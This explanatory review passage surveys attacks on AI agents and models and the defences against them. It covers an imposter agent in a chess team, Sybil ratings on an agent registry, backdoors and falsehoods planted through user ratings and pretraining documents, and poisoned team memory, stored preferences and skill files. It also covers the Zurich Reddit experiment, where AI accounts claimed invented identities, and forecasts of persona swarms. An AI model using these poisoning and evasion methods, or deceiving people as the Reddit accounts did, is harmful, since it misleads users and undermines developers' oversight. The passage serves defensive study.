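A single hostile agent can do a lot of damage in a small group. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess as a team against a chess engine. For each move, the agents received four candidates of varying quality. Each agent analysed one candidate, read the others' analyses, recommended a move and voted. In some games, one agent was an imposter that argued for weak moves.

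The researchers played 20 games under each condition and scored the final positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Four honest agents finished with a median of +198, about two pawns ahead. With a simple imposter the median fell to −116, and with an imposter whose tactics the researchers had refined through repeated trials, it fell to −284.5. Replacing one agent with a weak but honest player lowered the median only to +91, so either imposter did far more harm than the weak player.

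The imposter held one vote in four, and under the 3f + 1 rule four parties can tolerate one liar. But that rule only covers whether honest parties can agree when they all follow a fixed procedure. It doesn't prevent them from agreeing on a bad move, including one that a liar persuades them to vote for.

Warning the team that one member might be an imposter lowered its median score from +198 to +46.5 when there was no imposter. Honest agents accused one another, and some even accused themselves. The agents also generated 57% more reasoning text. When there was an imposter, the warning helped, raising the score against the refined version from −284.5 to +145.

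An outside detector, a small language model that read the discussion and silently expelled any agent it suspected, did better still. With it, the team reached +262, and over 20 games the detector expelled only one honest agent. But this test was easier in that the same agent was the imposter throughout each game, whereas in the other conditions the role passed to a random agent every turn. Expulsion also works only if the culprit can't return under a new name. Le Mercier and colleagues limit their conclusions to chess and this one model, and medians from 20 games are rough estimates.

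### Reviewers who share a funder

Researchers choose which agents are hostile in an experiment, but in the field someone has to identify them. ERC-8004 is a public system for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate the agent without showing that they have ever dealt with it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the system's use on three blockchains from its launch in January to 13 May 2026 and flagged most of the reviewers as likely Sybil identities, meaning multiple identities controlled by one party.

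| Blockchain | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Posting a rating costs a small fee, so a new account needs some of the blockchain's currency before it can post. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's funding by looking up who first sent the reviewer money, then who first sent money to that sender, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding traced back to the same account, including cases where the money had crossed from one blockchain to another.

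This can flag innocent people, because many unrelated customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may receive their first coins from the same account. Xiong and colleagues excluded money that came from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but an exchange can also pay out from an ordinary account. A company that opens and funds accounts for its users would also look much like a single operator.

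The method can also miss operators who fund every account from a different source, since they leave no common trail. Because it excludes smart contracts, it missed at least one blatant case, which the researchers found by a separate check. One operator had used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each gave top marks to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again.

The flagged reviewers' aims are less clear. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. Lower scores would be odd if the operators were promoting those agents, so some of this activity may have been automated rating or testing rather than fraud. The study didn't measure whether anyone chose an agent because of these ratings. The funding trails are good evidence that a few people were often behind many reviewers,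 but they don't show much about the harm done.

An attacker on ERC-8004 hardly needs multiple identities, because the standard's built-in summary takes a plain average of ratings and puts almost no limit on their size. If an agent has k ratings with an average of a, one rating of (k + 1)t − ka moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. The median fee for posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this attack, but one extra top rating would still lift the median agent above 90, because most agents have so few ratings.

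### From simulated populations to real ones

The exact percentages from these experiments are unlikely to hold on an open network, because none of the experiments mixed models and owners as such a network does. Each of Ashery and colleagues' populations ran on a single model, the chess team was four copies of one model, and the largest contamination runs used no model at all. A mixed population might be harder to sway, because an argument that works on one model may fail on another, or easier, if a few susceptible agents pass the message on to the rest. The naming thresholds don't show which is more likely, since they varied enormously even among three versions of Llama.

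*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models an emerging but still unreliable method, partly because the agents behave inconsistently. This matters most when researchers use agents as stand-ins for people. In these experiments the agents themselves are the subject, but a different prompt or a newer model could still change the result. Ashery and colleagues also found group bias under two other prompts, but reported no tipping points for them. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, so the thresholds are weak evidence about current models.

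Some differences probably make real agents harder to sway. Many can look up a fact or ask their owner, while the agents in the contamination runs could consult only their own records and one another's answers. Owners also give their agents instructions that a stranger's message might not override.

In the naming and contamination experiments, hostile agents met others no more often than honest agents did. On a real network, an operator can make its agents post more often, as a few accounts did on Moltbook, which gives an attacker an advantage. If each of m hostile agents posts r times as often as each of n honest ones, the hostile agents write rm/(n + rm) of all messages. For example, ten hostile agents that each post 20 times as often as each of 100 honest ones write two-thirds of the messages. A platform that only counts suspicious accounts would underestimate their share of the messages.

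The simulations also do not show how long the influence lasts after the hostile agents leave, which depends largely on what the other agents keep in memory.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to make identities or ratings expensive. Xiong and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating, or giving more weight to reviewers who have spent more. At the median fee on Base, 150 ratings cost about 41 cents, whereas a $5 deposit on each would tie up $750. Neither method requires anyone's name, so they reduce privacy only slightly, but they reduce openness more. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70, and few honest customers would put down $5 to review a service that cheap. Weighting by spending favours rich reviewers, including attackers.

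A system could also accept ratings only from customers who can prove they paid. This makes fake reviews more expensive, but it reveals what each reviewer bought, and someone has to check the proof. ERC-8004 has an optional field for proof of payment, but nobody verifies it. On Base, the funding method flagged 92.6% of the ratings that claimed such proof, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

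Giving one vote to each owner instead of each agent removes the advantage of running many agents. The operator with 150 agents then has one vote in 101, and their share falls from 60% to about 1%. This requires someone to know who owns each agent. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the most commonly proposed remedy for Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. It is also the only one that could eliminate them completely, provided the authority gives each party exactly one identity.

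The authority's records would link every agent to a person, and a leak or a court order could expose those records. The scheme would shut out people who lack the right papers or have a good reason to stay anonymous. An operator could still pay others to register on their behalf. It's also unclear who would run the scheme because, as Reid and colleagues note, open environments have no central governing authority.

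Xiong and colleagues propose a compromise that limits the influence of each group of accounts with a common funder. Users don't have to prove their identity. However, customers of the same exchange might have to share one vote, and a careful operator could avoid the limit by funding accounts separately.

Defenders can also map who influences whom and look for a few sources behind many opinions. This could let owners stay anonymous, but someone would have to watch their agents closely. The chess detector used the whole discussion as input, and Helm and colleagues' monitor relied on repeatedly testing a sample of agents with questions. Helm and colleagues warn that an observer who can only read posts, as on Moltbook, may detect much less.

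Researchers also disagree about how useful such a map would be. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* concludes that the pattern of connections hardly affects what a population ends up believing. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) takes the opposite view, and its experiments compare stubborn agents placed among the best-connected members, among the least connected, or at random. In simulations by Helm and colleagues, contamination rose with the number of contacts, which suggests that connections affect at least how far a message travels. But even an accurate map only identifies suspects, and removing them achieves little while their operator can cheaply open new accounts.

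## Experiments on how one participant can change what agents learn

A post on Moltbook influences an agent only while the post is in the agent's context, unless the agent saves something from it. To have a lasting effect, an outsider has to change something the agent will use again, which could be the model, the agent's memory or its skill files.

Developers train models on public web pages and sometimes on users' ratings, so almost anyone can contribute a little training data. A change to the model can affect all its users and lasts until further training weakens it or the developer replaces the model. People who talk to an agent, work alongside it or write what it reads can add to its memory. A planted memory lasts until someone deletes it, but it affects only the agents that consult it. Some agents write their own skill files from records of past tasks. Anyone who can add a record may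 influence these files, which can remain after the owner deletes the record.

### Ratings that teach a model falsehoods

Many chat products let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and some developers train later versions of the model on those ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could exploit this to change what the model tells everyone.

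Such a user can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers. The attack therefore uses prompts that make the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and the user rewards the false one. Given such prompts, GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, so using a stronger model does not prevent the false statement from being produced.

The researchers simulated the ratings and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on 200 malicious examples and 1,800 ordinary ones. One falsehood was about an invented animal called a wag. The rate at which the model chose the false description in multiple-choice questions rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the malicious prompts also included the question. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would probably have missed the attack.

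Ordinary ratings did little to dilute the malicious ones. With 100 malicious examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no malicious examples. A popular product might collect millions of ratings, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether 100 malicious ones would still have an effect among that many.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even 2,000 malicious examples in a set of 5,000 did not make it repeat the invented facts or news. With 5,000 in a set of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. 200 malicious examples were enough to make the model leave out a standard security check in 60% of its programs. The model already wrote such code some of the time, so the ratings only had to make it more common.

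The training method mattered too. With a second common method, Hillel and colleagues report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones, though they describe the results as comparable. The attack clearly works on a small model with the right training method, but it is much less certain that one person could change a major chatbot this way.

Developers also differ in how they use ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in production, reports that thumbs-up ratings were too biased to train on directly because users often gave them at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common. The developers instead used predicted ratings as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, which leaves an attacker with less influence. Cursor turns user interactions with its coding model into training signals and produces a new version about every five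 hours. An attack on such a system could reach other users the same day, although each update draws on billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these interactions.

### Documents planted in training data

Before a model learns from ratings, it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. That would make large models harder to attack because they train on more text.

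Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish only when the input contained a certain trigger, a kind of hidden behaviour called a backdoor.

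The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number needed may vary, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on its size and how far training has progressed.

A model that produces gibberish on cue is also very different from an agent that obeys an attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

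Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining collection, then post-trained the models on clean data to act as agents that work through a command line. When a request contained an ordinary-looking trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. A rare string of characters worked as a trigger for only 10.5% of prompts.

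That attack needed about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the rare trigger in a single training run, the command appeared for only 1.4% of prompts. The two studies together therefore don't show that 250 documents can take over an agent. However, the larger models in the experiment were easier to attack, and commercial models are much larger than any of them.

### Getting the documents into the collection

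An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. When they replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of those pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion to plain text. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters that remove low-quality pages.

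Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the collection would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, assuming that every site accepted them and that the archive later saved those pages. A fleet of agents, or even a simple script, could easily post that many, though it would be tedious for one person.

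Even so, 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 of the documents Souly and colleagues used. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments averaged 37.5 words. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims.

They also tested whether such text could make models favour one brand over another. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, their largest model's preference for the promoted brand rose by 19 percentage points. Only 2.6 points remained after post-training. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. Post-training may correct ordinary opinions because it includes many ordinary questions, but leave the backdoor in place because it never includes the trigger. If so, an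 outsider would find it harder to change a model's general views than to plant a rare, specific behaviour.

### Poisoning a team's memory

Agents' memory is a much smaller target than a model's training data. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one agent in a team of three and has no special access to the team's memory. The agents answer multiple-choice questions by discussing each one twice and then taking a majority vote. When the team gets a question right, the system saves the whole discussion. When the agents face a new question, they read the three saved discussions most similar to it.

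The attacker knows in advance which later question to target and which wrong answer to promote. During up to three earlier questions, the malicious agent helps the team find the right answer but adds a misleading note about the later one. The system then saves the note as part of a successful attempt. Ahn and Chang tested this attack on 100 target questions from each of three sets and measured how often the team switched from the right answer to the attacker's.

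| Questions | False claim made only in the later discussion | Poisoned memory, attacker absent | Poisoned memory, attacker present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| Medicine (MedMCQA) | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |

Agents found the same claim far more persuasive when it was presented as part of a past success than as one agent's opinion. In one medical case, an agent recognised the evidence for the right answer but followed the stored note. The attack worked least often on reasoning questions, where agents could work out the answer themselves.

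A different memory system, which organises past work and retrieves less of it, reduced the attacker's success rate to 22.2–39.5%. When the attacker was absent, the rate fell to 9.9–18.4%. The basic system was therefore unusually easy to exploit, partly because it gave agents whole discussions word for word.

The experiment assumed that the attacker knew the later question in advance. A contractor whose agent helps with the same monthly report might know it, but a stranger rarely would. The experiment also had only ten earlier questions, so a planted record competed with few others. A real team might have thousands of records, and the attacker's might never be retrieved.

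### Preferences that outlast the conversation

The attack in *From Storage to Steering* needs less foresight, because a stored preference for a tool can affect many tasks. The researchers gave agents a choice between safe and risky versions of 36 tools in each of two software frameworks. They had the agents save a preference for the risky version, cleared the conversation and assigned an ordinary task. Agents running GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of cases, compared with none when no preference had been saved.

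Planted preferences also disrupted the order of steps, such as checking a payment before sending it, in 52.8% to 69.4% of cases. They still worked after more than 30 rounds of conversation. Telling the agent to stop helped only briefly because it retrieved the same preference again in later tasks. Adding 100 harmless memories reduced the success rate only slightly, to between 91.7% and 100%.

These high rates partly reflect intended behavior. The default instructions told the agents to put stored preferences above general guidelines, and an assistant that ignored its user's preferences would be annoying. But removing that instruction lowered the rate only to 94.4% for two of the models and left the third at 100%.

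Getting the preference into another user's memory is harder. If an assistant keeps a separate memory for each user, an attacker who chats with it changes only their own. To reach someone else's, the attacker needs an assistant that shares memory between users or saves preferences from documents written by strangers. The experiment shows that a planted preference has a strong effect once stored, but not how often a stranger could plant one in a real product.

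### Skill files that outlive their source

Deleting a bad memory may not stop it from influencing an agent that has already turned it into something else, such as a skill file. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) studied two systems that turn records of past tasks into skill files. They added records that presented harmful actions as routine work, such as describing data theft as a backup. The attacker could not edit the skill files and had to rely on the system to write them.

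Ying and colleagues ran the same 25 tasks before and after deleting the records to test whether deletion would remove the effect. The system selected a skill that violated the safety rules in 10 tasks before deletion and 8 afterwards, which they report as 80% persistence. Deletion did not change the skill files, so the small drop may be chance. An owner who deletes only the records has not removed the attack.

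The rewriting also made the attack harder to spot. A language model acting as a safety reviewer flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills that one system, SkillX, made from them. Part of this drop may be because SkillX split 65 records into 264 skills. If a record produced four skills and only one contained the harmful action, a perfect reviewer would flag just 25% of them. The other system, Anything2Skill, gives a fairer comparison because it made only 30 skills from 27 records, and the share flagged still fell from 100% to 44.4%.

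The study is less informative about how often such an attack would succeed in practice. In the main test of SkillX, 305 of the 356 available skills came from poisoned records, a far higher share than a real attacker could expect. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the system selected a skill that their detectors flagged as harmful, without running the skill. In a small additional check, the model wrote dangerous code in three of four poisoned tasks.

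An attacker can exploit an agent's learning even when the lesson is partly correct. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a defence that writes its own security rules after an attack. The attacker provokes a real incident, and the defence stores a rule that stops the attack but also prevents the agent from doing legitimate work. Checking only whether the rule stops the attack would not reveal this problem.

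### Which attacks an ordinary user could carry out

| Attack | Access | Knowledge | Amount or attempts | Within reach of an ordinary user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or insecure answers through ratings | An account that can send prompts and rate answers | That the developer trains on ratings | 100 to 200 examples for the strongest effects | Yes, if the developer trains directly on ratings |
| Gibberish through training documents | A way to get text into the training data | Little about the model | 250 documents | Possibly, with automation |
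| Harmful commands through training documents | A way to get text into the training data | Little about the model | About 500,000 documents for a strong effect | Unlikely |
| Wrong answers through team memory | One agent in the team | The later question and the order of tasks | Up to three earlier tasks | Only for some insiders |
| Risky tools through stored preferences | A conversation with the agent, or a document it saves from | Which tools the agent uses | One or a few messages | Yes, if the memory is shared or accepts strangers' text |
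| Harmful skill files through task records | A record in the collection the agent learns from | Roughly how the agent writes skills | 65 disguised records in the test | Only if the agent learns from outsiders' records |

The ratings and stored-preference attacks are the most realistic for an ordinary person to carry out because they use features that products already offer. The stored-preference attack looks more dangerous for now because it needs only a few messages and, in an experiment on commercial models, it changed the agent's actions. The ratings attack depends on how the developer uses feedback, which an outsider usually can't see.

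Attackers who can run many accounts are more likely to succeed. A developer might notice 200 strange ratings from one user, but an operator could spread them across 200 fake accounts (Sybil identities). Automation helps less with attacks on team memory, where the main obstacle is predicting what the team will do next.

### Tracing, separating and delaying what agents learn

The most useful change to skill files would be to list the task records each one came from. An owner who deleted a bad record could then find and remove every skill based on it. Ying and colleagues propose this but did not test it. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, which is also untested. But knowing the source wouldn't be enough to protect a team's memory, because the malicious note comes from a legitimate member. Ahn and Chang argue that systems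 should check individual statements instead of trusting everything said during a successful task.

The experiments included a reviewer that checked discussions for suspicious behaviour after they had ended. If an attack is counted as stopped when the reviewer flagged any part of it, the success rate fell from 79.5% to 45.8% on common misconceptions, but only from 79.1% to 67.2% on medicine, where false claims are harder to recognise. By the time of the review, a real team might already have acted on the wrong answer.

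Keeping each user's memory separate would stop one person's conversations from changing another person's agent, but it would also prevent useful shared learning. An agent could still save a stranger's text into its own user's memory. *From Storage to Steering* tested a related defence that stores system rules apart from user preferences. Separate storage alone helped little in most cases. Adding an instruction that system rules come first reduced the rate at which agents chose risky tools to between 2.8% and 8.3% in three of the six combinations of model and framework. In the other three, the rate remained between 58.3% and 100%, so a developer would have to test this defence on the exact system it is meant to protect.

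Summarising conversations before saving them also helped. It cut the share of planted preferences that reached memory from nearly all to between 61.1% and 63.9%, but those that got through still worked every time.

Delaying updates would give developers time to look for clusters of odd ratings, and website owners time to delete spam before it enters a training collection. None of these studies measured how much a delay would help, and it would help little unless someone used the time to check. Developers could delay only the feedback from new accounts, but an attacker could let accounts age first, as Zenity did on Moltbook.

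Some poisoned material will probably get through, so agents' actions need checks too. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's permissions and requiring approval for risky commands, which could stop a harmful action whether it came from training, memory or a skill file. Ying and colleagues tested a simple check that blocks actions matching a list of known patterns. It stopped every attack in 15 tasks on SkillX, but 85% still succeeded on Anything2Skill, which described the same actions in different words. Adding patterns for the attacks it had missed lowered this to 20%, but an attacker could test against the new list and look for wording it doesn't cover.

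## One team behind many AI personas: the Reddit persuasion experiment

Fleets can write for people as well as for other agents. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-written accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. Members post opinions for others to argue against, and a poster who reconsiders because of a reply awards it a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and neither its moderators nor Reddit knew about the experiment.

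### How the accounts worked

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unpublished draft, describes the researchers' method. Their software randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. Community-style replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In every case, the software generated 16 candidates, a model chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

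Many comments claimed invented identities or experiences. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that 42.9% of the comments in the released archive claimed such an identity or experience. 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the profiling model's instructions falsely stated that the users had consented.

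The team tried to launch 34 accounts. Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The remaining 13 averaged 10 to 15 comments a day, which must be their combined total, because the moderators counted about 1,700 comments over the four months, or roughly 14 a day.

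### Why the persuasion rates are weak evidence

The draft measured persuasion by the share of comments that earned a delta.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-style AI | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The very large gap between people and AI does not come from a like-for-like comparison. The researchers assigned posts at random among the three AI methods and assigned none to human writers. The human figure covers all direct replies, presumably including careless ones, whereas each AI comment had won a tournament and passed a researcher's check. The draft reports that the result held after accounting for the AI's quick replies, which removes speed as a possible explanation. In a fairer test, skilled people would have answered a random share of the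 same posts.

Deleted posts may also have inflated the AI rates. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. Posters who heard nothing convincing may have been more likely to delete their posts. But even if none of the deleted posts had earned a delta and deletions were spread evenly, the AI rates would be between 4% and 8%, still above 2.7%. The lack of a proper human comparison is therefore probably the more serious weakness.

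The invented identities make the result harder to interpret, because a person who falsely claimed to be a trauma counsellor might also have earned more deltas than the average commenter. Posters also award deltas in public, on a forum they came to for objections, and nobody checked whether they still held their new views a month later. The profiling caused much of the outrage, but there was no detectable difference between personalised and generic replies, which did about equally well.

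The accounts also hardly ever worked together. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 discussions, so nearly every poster met only one of them. The experiment tested separate debaters controlled by one team, and it provides almost no evidence about a crowd of personas that appear to agree.

### How the university and Reddit responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum in late April. The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

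The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It initially told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. After Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish, and its ethics committee promised stricter reviews.

Some of the harm didn't depend on whether the posts changed anyone's mind. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work without that trust.

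### The forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, consider what might happen if such personas did work together. Their article, published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied voices, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They write that one adversary could run thousands of these personas.

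They argue that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Ten neighbours who independently complain about a new road give a resident more information than one neighbour who complains ten times. A swarm can make one complaint look like ten independent ones, with different names, histories and reasons. It can also plant the same view in communities that normally disagree, so that the view seems to have support from all sides. Real people who believe this false consensus may then repeat it.

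Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank posts, what advertisers pay for and how the public reacts. The documented evidence in the article consists of laboratory studies in which AI changed beliefs, deepfakes in several 2024 election campaigns, and fabricated news sites. None of these is a swarm as the article defines it. The article's claim that swarms could suddenly change their own norms is based on Ashery and colleagues' naming experiments, in which every participant was an AI agent.

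Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example is a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use the case to illustrate that operations run by people are expensive and slow, which AI could overcome. But if the operation failed because it rarely reached anyone open to persuasion, cheaper posts would not have helped much.

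### Three small operations and their audiences

Evidence from real operations suggests that finding an audience is still the main difficulty. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. Three were each run by a single operator or a small company.

| Operation | Who ran it | Accounts | Output | Evidence of a real audience |
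|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One person | 29 Claude accounts | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels, no sign of wider reach |
| Political posts in Kenya | One person | One Claude account, number of X accounts not given | Batches of 50 posts | None |
| News sites for paying clients | A French advertising agency | One Claude account, about 70 websites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement |

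The account numbers measure different things. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection, so these weren't 29 personas. One program requested fake stories in fixed batches, and another scheduled the videos on YouTube. The operator in Kenya supplied the political message and used Claude to make it sound as if it came from many ordinary people, then used the same method to advertise shops.

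The French network comes closest to a swarm. It gave its websites invented journalists and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different readers. But Anthropic describes content produced to fixed formats and lengths, and does not report personas that remembered conversations or adapted to replies. The network also had a very small audience.

These cases probably understate what such operations can achieve. Anthropic sees them while they are being prepared, and it shut some down before they could build an audience. It sees little of what happens after the content leaves its service, and nothing of operators who run open-weight models on their own computers. Still, a lone operator can match a newsroom's output far more easily than it can attract as many readers. The operations in Anthropic's report with the widest real audiences used state media, which already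 had listeners.

### Covert and open persuasion

Weak persuasion by the models probably doesn't explain the small audiences. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters in conversation and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. But the people in such studies have already agreed to a conversation, while an operator first has to get people to start one.

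Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot could change people's views by covertly arguing against them. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, when the topic fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

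The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. When opinions were treated as votes on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. The 95% interval for the covert shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on that measure could have been zero.

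Part of the explanation is that the argument rarely came up. Basic income appeared in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of its members never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But adjusting for this only doubled the estimated effect, to 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open.

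The timing of the questions may have exaggerated the contrast, because people answered them immediately after the open conversation, while most covert remarks were days or weeks old. Among people who had an opening for a covert remark in the last 24 hours, the effect was larger (0.099) but still less than a third of the open conversation's. Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it.

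Unlike the chatbot, which had to hide that it was arguing at all, the Zurich accounts argued openly and hid only who was arguing. Their comments had a median length of 226 words, and they replied to people who had asked for objections. In those respects they resembled the open conversation more than the covert one. An operator with many personas can likewise search for people who are already discussing a subject, instead of waiting for it to come up. The 1-point result is therefore not an upper limit on the effect personas could have.

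It does make large effects from passing remarks less likely. People who invite an argument are also scarce. Even at the draft's highest rate of 18%, an operator who wanted 10,000 deltas would need about 56,000 posts from people willing to be challenged. The operator could add accounts to write the replies, but would still depend on other people for the posts.

Neither experiment tested whether many personas are more persuasive than one, so the question is still open. Velez and colleagues used a single chatbot, and the Zurich accounts almost never appeared together. A direct test would show people the same arguments, in the same total amount of text, from either one account or twenty that seem independent. If the twenty were much more persuasive, the fear of false consensus would be well founded.

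### Detection and its errors

Reddit's filters caught 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts, but the company didn't realise they belonged to one experiment. The other 13 kept posting until the researchers revealed them, and the draft says no forum user ever voiced a suspicion that they were AI. Reddit later said it had refined its automated tools, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. It's unclear how many genuine new users the filters removed in the same two weeks.

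That number matters because fake accounts may be a small minority. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are personas, and its detector catches 62% of the personas but wrongly flags 1% of real users. It would flag 620 personas and 9,990 real users, so about 94% of the flagged accounts would belong to real users. The platform could require stronger evidence before acting, but it would then miss more personas.

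The French network's sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another, which helped expose the network. Anthropic also linked the sites through their shared hosting. Researchers looked for similar matches in text and timing on Moltbook. In either setting, careful operators can avoid leaving such signs. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns are hard to tell from fleets, and warn that people could also falsely accuse real opponents of being bots to discredit them.

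AI companies can sometimes spot an operation before any posts reach a platform. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to its service after a ban. Outsiders can test a public chatbot for hidden persuasion by asking it the same questions repeatedly, as Velez and colleagues suggest. That doesn't work for scattered personas, because investigators would first have to know which accounts to question.

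The penalty for a suspicious account should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is. A shadow ban is useful against a fleet because its operator may waste days on posts that nobody sees. A real person banned by mistake may also waste days this way, not knowing there is anything to appeal.

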